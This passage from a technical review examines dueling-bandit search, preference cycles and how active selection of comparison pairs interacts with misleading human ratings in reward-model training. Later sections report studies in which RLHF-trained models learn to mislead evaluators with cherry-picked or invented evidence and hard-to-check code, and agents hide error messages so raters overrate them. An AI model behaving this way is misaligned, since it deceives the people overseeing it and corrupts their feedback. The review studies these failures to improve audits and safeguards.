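where *w* is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. In the population that the raters come from, there are therefore no cycles, and a reward model fits perfectly. The cycles appear only because the theorem takes the majority of a small, fixed panel as the preference to represent.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. A panel of three raters would still form a cycle about 2.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% if the weights were equal. With these weights, the probability of a cycle would fall towards zero as the panel grew.

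The theorem matters most to a developer who wants to reproduce the majority verdicts of a few particular people. Developers who collect one answer per pair from many raters usually want to learn what the wider population prefers. But this model has no groups with different tastes, so it excludes cycles that real populations may contain. Condorcet's three groups, for instance, would form a cycle no matter how many people belonged to them.

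Real raters may also have no preference between two paraphrases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters typically rank only a few responses, and that training stops before it reaches the extreme outcome the theory describes. They leave open how badly a reward model misrepresents preferences that contain a cycle. If the majorities in a cycle are all 51%, predicting the wrong favourite for one pair does little harm.

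### Counting cycles in judgments of responses

Most of the human results in the table compare whole systems, averaged over many prompts. They don't show how often people's preferences among responses to a single prompt form a cycle, which is what matters for a reward model.

Measuring how often no option beats all the others takes many answers per pair, because rater noise creates false cycles. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C, so there is no true cycle. With one answer per pair, the answers would still form a cycle 22% of the time. With the majority of 25 raters on each pair, the results would form a cycle about 4% of the time. A useful study would compare the number of cycles observed with the number expected from noise alone.

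Cycles in an AI judge's verdicts need a separate count from cycles in people's majority preferences, because the two can have different causes. Consistent people who disagree with each other can produce a majority cycle, but a cycle in a single AI judge's verdicts means the judge is inconsistent, perhaps because it weighs accuracy more heavily in one comparison and style in another.

### How a search fails

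In the cycle from the earlier section on winners that always exist, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. By the single-pair formula with a 5% error, these contests take about 600, 10 and 150 queries, respectively.

Interleaved Filter, which replaces its candidate whenever the candidate loses, gives an answer that depends on where it starts:

| First candidate | Contests settled | Answer | Queries |
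| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C beats A, then B beats C | B | about 310 |
| B | B beats C, then A beats B | A | about 610 |
| C | B beats C, then A beats B | A | about 620 |

Each run looks like a normal success because every option the algorithm eliminated had lost a fair comparison. But if the algorithm returns A, 60% of raters would prefer C, which it eliminated without comparing it with A enough times to detect that preference. Haddenhorst and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed.

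An algorithm that removes every option with a proven loss would instead remove all three, after about 760 queries. This failure is more useful if the algorithm reports the empty list, because an empty list proves there is no winner. An algorithm that stops only when one option has beaten all the others would never stop.

The earlier four-option example from Komiyama and colleagues shows how much some algorithms rely on the assumption that one option beats all the others. Option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4, which form a cycle. RMED2FH, a version of the RMED algorithm, can accept option 1 without determining whether it beats each of the others, because comparing those three with one another shows that each loses to another option.

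Now suppose that option 1 loses to each of the other three with probability 0.6. The contests among options 2, 3 and 4 are unchanged, so a learner that relied only on them would still name option 1 as the winner, which is now wrong. Checking option 1's own three contests would reveal the mistake, but it would take about 450 queries (150 per contest), compared with 28 for the original proof.

In experiments on simulated searches, Zoghi and colleagues chose five rankers with no Condorcet winner and ran RUCB, which assumes that there is one. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of queries, so it kept showing poor options at a steady rate however long it ran. Their Copeland algorithm, CCB, had the lowest regret of all the methods in that test. When they chose rankers that did have a Condorcet winner, CCB still did slightly better than RUCB.

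Dropping the assumption can increase regret when a winner does exist, however. Komiyama and colleagues found that RMED1, another version of RMED, had the lowest regret on a set of 16 rankers with a winner but a large regret on a set of 16 without one. Their Copeland algorithm did much better on the second set, with less than a third of CCB's regret.

### Testing for a winner during the search

Haddenhorst and colleagues' learner either names a Condorcet winner or reports that there isn't one, with a limited probability of error in both cases. They call this combination of testing and identification "testification".

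The most obvious method settles every pair and then looks for a winner in the results. A cheaper method has two stages:

1. Run an ordinary search that finds the Condorcet winner reliably if there is one.
2. Compare the option it returns with each of the others.

If the candidate beats every other option, it is the winner. If it loses to any of them, there is probably no winner, because the search would have found one. In the three-option cycle, if the search returned A, A would fail this check by losing to C.

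Haddenhorst and colleagues assume that every gap is larger than some known value *h*. Their rule for a single contest then stops when one option's lead, its wins minus its losses, exceeds

ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) / ln((1/2 + *h*)/(1/2 − *h*)),

rounded up, where *e* is the accepted error for that contest. Take 28 options whose gaps are all just above 0.05. To keep the error of the check at 2.5% across 27 contests, a lead of about 35 is enough. The better option gains about one win of lead per ten queries, so each contest takes about 350 queries and the whole check takes about 9,500. The search for the candidate comes on top of this. Settling all 378 pairs with a total error of 5% would take about 170,000.

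When no option beats all the others, the two-stage method may end with an unnecessary check, because the search may already have shown that every option loses to another. To avoid this, Haddenhorst and colleagues designed Noisy Tournament Sampling, which searches and tests at the same time. It builds on a method for contests without noise, in which a knockout tournament among 28 options takes 27 contests and leaves one unbeaten. That option has already won four or five contests, so about 22 more will show whether it beats all the others. The total is about 50 contests, whereas comparing every pair would take 378. In their experiments, Noisy Tournament Sampling did better than the two-stage method.

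A developer can also run the method as a monitor alongside any algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner exists. The monitor uses the answers the algorithm already collects to check whether a Condorcet winner is still possible, but it can't determine which option wins in pairs that the algorithm never shows raters.

No test can avoid the winner's close contests. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that, when a winner exists, any reliable test needs on average at least

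*c* × ln(1/*d*) × Σ 1/*g*(*i*)²

queries, where *g*(*i*) is the gap by which the winner beats option *i*, *d* is the larger of the two accepted errors and *c* is a constant. This is the old sum from the search for a Condorcet winner, which the algorithm of Saad and colleagues can sometimes avoid. In the earlier example with 100 options, a test would need about a million queries instead of about 10,400, ignoring constants and logarithms, because it can't skip the winner's contest with its one close rival.

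### When to switch to another definition

If every option has clearly lost to another, more queries won't produce a Condorcet winner, and the learner should switch straight away. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the von Neumann lottery only uses options from the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. The learner can therefore narrow the list to this group first. In the web-search data of Dudík and colleagues, most lotteries used either one option or three, so when there was no Condorcet winner, the lottery usually chose among three options. A Borda winner can lie outside the group, so a developer who prefers that rule shouldn't narrow the list this way.

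When the top two options are nearly tied, accepting any option within a set tolerance of the best makes more sense than changing the definition of a winner. Suppose one finalist has won 51% of 1,000 queries against the other. Its true win rate is probably between 48% and 54%, and if it is 51%, finding out which finalist is better would take about 15,000 queries. The developer may never learn whether there is a Condorcet winner, but if both finalists clearly beat everything else, it hardly matters which one the developer picks.

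If the budget is too small from the start to check a candidate's contests against the other options, the developer can use a definition that always has a winner, or report the candidate along with its unsettled contests. Switching to Borda scores halfway through a knockout search can be a problem, because the search collects few answers about the options it drops early and doesn't choose their opponents at random. The average win rates of those options are therefore poor estimates of their Borda scores.

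It is best to choose the fallback rule before seeing any answers, because the choice can easily determine which option wins. In the search-ranker matrices of Zoghi and colleagues, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51% of the time.

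## Whether active selection gathers the pairs on which raters are misled

When no option beats all the others, the majority's preferences don't settle which is best. A different problem arises when the majority clearly prefers the worse option. Dueling-bandit theory doesn't allow for this, because it defines the better option as the one most raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer A to B on a misleading pair, an algorithm that picks A has learned their preference correctly but chosen the worse response.

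We can't tell from the votes alone which pairs are misleading. Identifying them takes an independent standard, such as a set of tests for a computer program or the judgment of experts with no time limit. Many pairs have no such standard. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that annotation projects often assume a single true label where people can reasonably differ. For example, a 60–40 split over two poems may reflect only a difference in taste.

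The concern about active selection is that it may send raters an unusually large share of misleading pairs. The argument has five steps:

1. Unfamiliar or complex responses make the reward model uncertain.
2. The same features make responses harder for people to judge, and on some pairs most people choose wrongly.
3. A rule that looks for uncertainty therefore picks misleading pairs more often than random selection would.
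4. Raters keep giving the same wrong answer, so the reward model becomes confident in it.
5. Training a language model against that reward model makes such responses more common.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole chain in one experiment.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose that misleading pairs make up 10% of the pool. Raters are right on 40% of them and on 80% of the ordinary pairs. With random selection, the share of correct labels is

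0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

Now suppose a selection rule is *k* times as likely to pick any given misleading pair as any given ordinary one. If misleading pairs make up a share *q* of the pool, their share of the queries is

*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

| How much more readily the rule picks misleading pairs | Share of queries | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally (random selection) | 10% | 76% |
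| Twice | 18% | 73% |
| Five times | 36% | 66% |
| Ten times | 53% | 59% |

Random selection doesn't protect the reward model from misleading pairs either. In 1,000 random queries, about 100 are misleading. If those pairs share a feature that the reward model can recognise, there is about a 97% chance that most of the 100 answers will favour the worse response. With more data, the model would learn the same mistake under either method, but it learns the mistake sooner under active selection, which may also spread it further.

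Suppose, as an example of how a mistake can spread, that a crude reward model scores only how assertive a response sounds. In every misleading pair, the worse response is the more assertive one, and raters pick it 60% of the time. In ordinary pairs, assertiveness has nothing to do with quality, so raters pick the more assertive response half the time. Over all queries, the more assertive response wins 51% of comparisons under random selection and 53.6% under a rule that picks misleading pairs five times as readily as ordinary ones. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives assertive responses a bonus of 0.04 with random selection and 0.14 with the other rule. The reward model adds that bonus to every assertive response, including those in ordinary pairs.

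### Are uncertain pairs the ones people get wrong?

Direct evidence on raters is old and comes from other tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) had two astrophysics PhD students mark the names of instruments, celestial objects and similar things in 1,000 sentences from astronomy abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them. The students agreed with each other less on the sentences that active selection would have picked first, and they generally spent longer on each word.

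The relationship was weak, and across all sentences the correlation between annotators' agreement and the models' disagreement was only −0.09 to −0.15. Active selection still reached the same performance with 38.5% less annotated text. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because annotators can agree by making the same mistake.

*dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of animals that look alike, also contains evidence of extra difficulty, since people took almost a second longer, on average, to label images chosen by uncertainty sampling than random ones. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assumes that an annotator's chance of error rises with the learner's uncertainty. This is reasonable for designing an algorithm, but simulations based on the assumption can't test it.

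The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues offers a better test because it has trusted answers, although they didn't design it for this purpose. Sending people only the sentences on which the AI checker had low confidence would have raised the crowd workers' error rate from 19.4% to 28.7%, about nine percentage points. In the example above, picking misleading pairs five times as readily raises the error rate by ten points.

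That similarity is partly luck. The sentences weren't preference pairs, the confidence didn't come from a reward model, and the researchers chose a threshold that favours sentences people judge fairly well. Crowd workers were still right on most of the low-confidence sentences, so most of those weren't misleading. The result supports a link between a model's uncertainty and human error, but it doesn't show how many of the errors came from sentences that mislead most people.

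Much stronger evidence shows that active selection can gather examples that are hard for *models*. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The models couldn't learn about 25–30% of the examples in the datasets, and active selection picked these early, turning to easier examples only when the hard ones ran low.

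Some groups of these examples required reading text in the image, while others required outside knowledge or had several acceptable answers. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly these examples, active selection became up to two or three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a tenth or a quarter of the pool helped less.

However, examples that are hard for a model may be easy for a person. One of the questions was "What is the first word on the black car?", which anyone who can read the picture can answer. Labelling errors were rare in these datasets, and the experiment took its answers from existing labels. Karamcheti and colleagues therefore only partly support the third step. They show that a selection rule can concentrate on one kind of troublesome example, but those examples were hard for the learner rather than for people.

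Similarly, when Melikidze and colleagues applied their InfoMax rule to preference pairs, it favoured responses from erratic models. But an AI judge supplied the labels, so that experiment also doesn't show what human raters would have done.

Two studies used comparisons made by crowds. In *Active Learning for Argument Strength Estimation*, Kees, Fromm and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two arguments people find more convincing. On both datasets, the model was about 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points less accurate with each of the three uncertainty rules than with random selection. Zhou and Biyik, as described earlier, found no benefit from active queries with crowd labels. Misleading pairs could explain both results, but so could ordinary noise, differences in taste or a poor measure of uncertainty.

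No published study appears to have compared how often human raters are wrong on actively chosen preference pairs with how often they are wrong on random pairs from the same pool. The claim that active selection gathers misleading pairs is therefore an inference. Researchers could easily test it with programs or factual questions, where the right answer is known. Raters would judge both sets of pairs without knowing which set a pair came from, and the researchers would compare the error rates.

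### What consistent wrong answers do to the learner

An ensemble's disagreement measures uncertainty about what raters will say, and it disappears once the members can predict the raters, whether or not the raters are right. Suppose one member predicts that raters will pick the better response 80% of the time, another predicts 40%, and we start by weighting them equally. The pair is misleading, and only four of the ten raters we ask pick the better response. Bayes' rule then gives the second member 98% of the weight, and the variance of the predictions falls from 0.04 to about 0.003.

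This also limits how long active selection concentrates on misleading pairs. A rule based on disagreement stops selecting them once the members agree. A rule based on entropy may select them for longer, because a predicted preference of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for an ordinary pair at 80%. But if 95% of raters choose the wrong response, the entropy drops to 0.29 bits once the model has learned to predict their choices, and neither rule is likely to select similar pairs again. Active selection may therefore gather mildly misleading pairs but soon stop selecting the most misleading ones.

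Simulations show that the pattern of errors matters. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011), in *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, trained a classifier to recognise three meanings of the German verb *drohen* ("to threaten") and inserted errors into the labels. The errors were either random or imitated a biased annotator who labels some examples of a rarer meaning as the most common one. With errors in 20% of the pool and 500 added labels, one active method reached 75.5% accuracy with random errors and 68.4% with biased ones. Random selection reached 70.8%.

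It's unclear from the paper whether the data for random selection also contained the biased errors, so the comparison between 68.4% and 70.8% may be unfair to the active method. The comparison between the two kinds of error is more reliable. Active selection didn't gather the wrong labels here. In one run with biased errors, 93 of the 1,200 examples it picked had wrong labels (7.8%), compared with 173 of the 2,002 in the pool (8.6%). This isn't surprising, because Rehbein and Ruppenhofer chose which labels to change without regard to how difficult the examples were. But the result shows that consistent errors can do harm even when the selection rule doesn't favour them.

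Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, did make errors depend on difficulty. He compared errors spread evenly over the examples with errors that became more likely near the boundary between the two classes, keeping the average error rate the same. The experiment used three small classification problems, about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals, with up to 120 labels each. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on the main measure, which averages accuracy over the learning process.

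On the breast tumour data, errors on hard cases reduced this advantage by about one point more than evenly spread errors did, but on the other two datasets they made no clear difference. Even with errors in 30% of the pool, uncertainty sampling never fell behind random sampling on the main measure. Uy also compared runs in which the learner had received about the same number of wrong labels, to check whether errors do more damage when they fall on hard cases. He found no extra damage, and on the telescope data evenly spread errors were sometimes worse.

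These results are reassuring about hard cases, but they don't cover misleading ones. Uy capped the chance of error at 45%, so the right answer was always the more likely one, and collecting enough votes would always have revealed it. In Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's simulation, by contrast, the errors all went in the same direction. The two studies suggest that active selection works fairly well when raters are unsure, and much less well when they are consistently biased.

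In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which wrong labels produce more wrong labels. They trained language models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answered each problem several times, and training treated its most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. Before each collapse, the share of correct labels fell steadily, because training on wrong answers made the model's most common answer more likely to be wrong the next time. When the researchers left the wrong labels out of training, performance stayed stable.

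The votes came from the model being trained, whose judgments change with every training step. Human raters don't learn from the reward model in this way, so their judgments would not deteriorate for the same reason. But the responses they see change during training, which can select for ones that are harder to judge.

### Training that makes responses harder to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two seven-billion-parameter language models. The first answered questions from QuALITY, a set of reading tests with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The second wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether each came from before or after the training.

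Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the reading answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers determined the right answers for QuALITY from people who had worked without a time limit, and for APPS from an average of 34 tests per problem.

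| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, human judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column gives the false-positive rate, calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary come from the first and third rows and are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs.

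In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. Their accuracy of 41.5% is close to the 40% that the example above assumes for misleading pairs. More votes of the same kind would have made the majority vote less accurate.

Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. On QuALITY, people used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). The reading model had become better at presenting invented or cherry-picked evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that failed in fewer of the places people usually check. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

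The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On QuALITY they more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people much less often, so the flawed reward probably caused this.

Their study supports the fifth step of the argument, but it involved no active selection. People judged single outputs, not pairs, and for APPS, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which stood in for human judgment. The models were also small by today's standards. The study shows that a reward with human blind spots can make responses more misleading no matter how developers choose the comparisons behind it, even if they choose them at random.

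Some raters are misled because they see only part of what an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study training with such raters in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one of their examples, an agent installing software can hide its error messages. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and shows an error whenever it fails, while another succeeds 50% of the time and always hides its errors. A rater who takes a clean log as a sign of success will estimate a success rate of 100% for the second agent and 60% for the first.

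They prove that training on such judgments can reward an agent for hiding its failures, or for giving up some real performance to make its successes more visible. More time or more votes won't correct the rater in the example, because all the raters see the same clean log. The models in an ensemble trained on their answers would soon all predict that clean logs are preferred, so selecting comparisons by uncertainty would not pick these out either.

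### Uncertainty as a guide to careful checking

Supporters of active selection can accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion, because if uncertain pairs contain more errors, a more reliable judge can help most on those pairs.

In the example, suppose that an expert is right 95% of the time on every kind of pair. On 100 random pairs, the expert would give 19 more correct labels than ordinary raters. On 100 pairs chosen by a rule that is five times as likely to pick a misleading pair as any other, the expert would give 29 more. Concentrating misleading pairs therefore makes expert labels more valuable, even though it makes quick votes less valuable. A developer with both kinds of rater could use uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to experts, as in the fact-checking study.

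This works only if the uncertainty is informative. Jain and colleagues stress that their method needs a well-calibrated AI rater, one that is more accurate when it is more confident. A reward model trained on misleading pairs may fail this condition on the pairs where raters are consistently wrong, because it is confident about them. Its confidence then reflects how likely it is to agree with the raters, even when they are wrong.

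Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how to choose what to check. They gave their mathematics models a limited number of true answers. Training still collapsed when they used these for random problems, or for problems chosen by how the model's answers were distributed. They got the best results by correcting the labels whose correction would change the training signal the most. Finding those labels requires knowing the true answers, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict them.

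The practical version keeps the model's own label for problems where that label is probably right, obtains the true answer where a mistake would matter most, and drops the remaining problems. With true answers for 20% of the problems, it consistently did better than training on the model's votes alone. For human feedback, this suggests considering how much harm a wrong label would do, as well as how likely the label is to be wrong. But few preference pairs have a definitive answer, as mathematics problems do.

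### What an audit sample can detect

An audit compares raters' answers with trusted ones on a random sample of pairs. It can catch errors that both the raters and the reward model are confident about, because a pair's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on confidence. The number of pairs needed depends on the question, as these approximate figures for the example show.

| Purpose of the audit | Pairs to check |
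| --- | --- |
| Estimate raters' accuracy (76%) to within five points | 280 |
| Detect that active selection lowers accuracy from 76% to 66% | 300 from each method |
| Find at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of the pool | 300 |
| Show that raters are usually wrong on a kind that makes up 10% of the pool | 1,500 |

The first and third figures are for 95% confidence. The second gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At an hour per pair, checking 280 pairs would take one expert seven 40-hour weeks.

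The last figure uses the earlier formula for a single pair. The gap between 40% and 50% is 0.1, so the formula requires about 150 misleading pairs, and only one random pair in ten is misleading. If the developer can already recognise suspicious pairs, checking 150 of them directly takes less work.

Far fewer pairs are enough to show that raters do unusually badly on misleading pairs. An audit of 200 random pairs would include about 20 misleading ones, and raters would be wrong on about 12 of these. If their error rate on them were the usual 20%, the chance of 12 or more errors in 20 would be about one in 10,000.

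The pattern is hard to notice. Those 200 pairs would produce about 48 errors, 36 of them from ordinary pairs. An auditor who only counted errors would see a rate of 24% and might attribute them all to noise. To find the misleading pairs, the auditor has to group the errors by features such as length, topic, assertive tone or the model that wrote the response. With enough features, some group will have a high error rate by chance, so the auditor should check any suspicious group on a fresh sample.

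Rare kinds of pairs are even harder to audit. If the auditor finds one mislabeled pair from a kind that makes up 1% of the pool, the error could be an ordinary rater mistake. A small random audit can show whether the labels are broadly reliable, but it can't rule out a rare kind of response that fools nearly all raters. Training may later make that kind common, so the developer has to repeat the audit on responses from the newly trained model.

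Many projects already check their raters with questions whose answers are known, but these often test only whether a rater is paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects pairs on which a reward model is most certain, because people's answers on them are highly predictable. A careful rater can pass all such questions and still be wrong on every misleading pair.

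Detecting poor raters can take many checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that good raters are harder to tell from poor ones the more alike their answers are. On a misleading pair, careful and careless raters may give the same answer.

The trusted answers also have to be more accurate than the ratings they are used to check. A second group of raters with the same three minutes, or the same incomplete log, would make many of the same mistakes. The auditor can run a much larger set of tests on a program, and may need the full record of an agent's actions. The reward model's predictions are also worth comparing with the trusted answers, since the model can learn a mistake from one group of pairs and apply it to others.

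### Caps, weights and filters

A developer can limit how many queries go to any one kind of pair. In the example, capping misleading pairs at 15% of queries would make 74% of labels correct, compared with 66% without the cap. But the developer can't cap misleading pairs directly, because nobody knows in advance which they are. The cap has to apply to something visible, such as the topic or the model that wrote the response, so it will also exclude some useful pairs. Karamcheti and colleagues could identify the troublesome examples in their study only after training a model on the whole labelled pool.

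Choosing some of the queries at random is simpler. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies errors in AI-labelled text, describes an active method that mixes in 10% random picks for stability. In the example, a 10% random share would reduce the share of misleading pairs only from 36% to 33% and raise accuracy by one percentage point. Making half the queries random would reduce the share of misleading pairs to 23% and raise accuracy to 71%. A 10% random share is therefore more useful as a source of pairs to audit than as protection against bad labels.

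Reweighting corrects for the selection rule after the answers come in. If the rule is five times as likely to pick a misleading pair as an ordinary one, the developer gives each misleading pair a fifth of the weight of an ordinary pair. Their weighted share falls back to 10%, and the weighted accuracy returns to 76%. Reweighting somewhat reduces precision, since 1,000 queries with these weights give about the same precision as 780 equally weighted ones.

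However, the raters are still right on only 40% of the misleading pairs, so the reward model can learn the wrong preferences from them. Reweighting removes only the extra harm that active selection does compared with random selection. It also reduces the influence of every pair that the rule was likely to select, including informative pairs that were labelled correctly.

Another approach is to filter out wrong labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) builds a filter into query selection. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer tested an earlier filter on their biased errors. This filter trained five classifiers on generalised versions of the labels collected so far, and rejected a new label if all five agreed on a different one. In the run where active selection picked 93 wrong labels, the filter rejected 41 of them, along with 64 correct labels. It usually improved results when there were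 many errors, and active selection with the filter did at least as well as random selection at biased error rates of up to 26%.

That filter's classifiers started by learning from a small set of carefully checked labels. Without such a set, they would learn from the same biased answers they were supposed to check. Once most labels of a given kind are wrong, a filter that rejects disagreeing labels will reject the correct ones.

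The remaining safeguard is to send flagged pairs to stronger judges, as the section on paying for better judgments describes. Another result from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which measured agreement with a set of trusted human labels in two ways, suggests how much good tools can help. People working without AI tools scored 81% and 76%, while people given a language model and relevant retrieved examples scored 93% and 84%. The trusted labels also came from people, though, so a mistake those people shared would count as correct.
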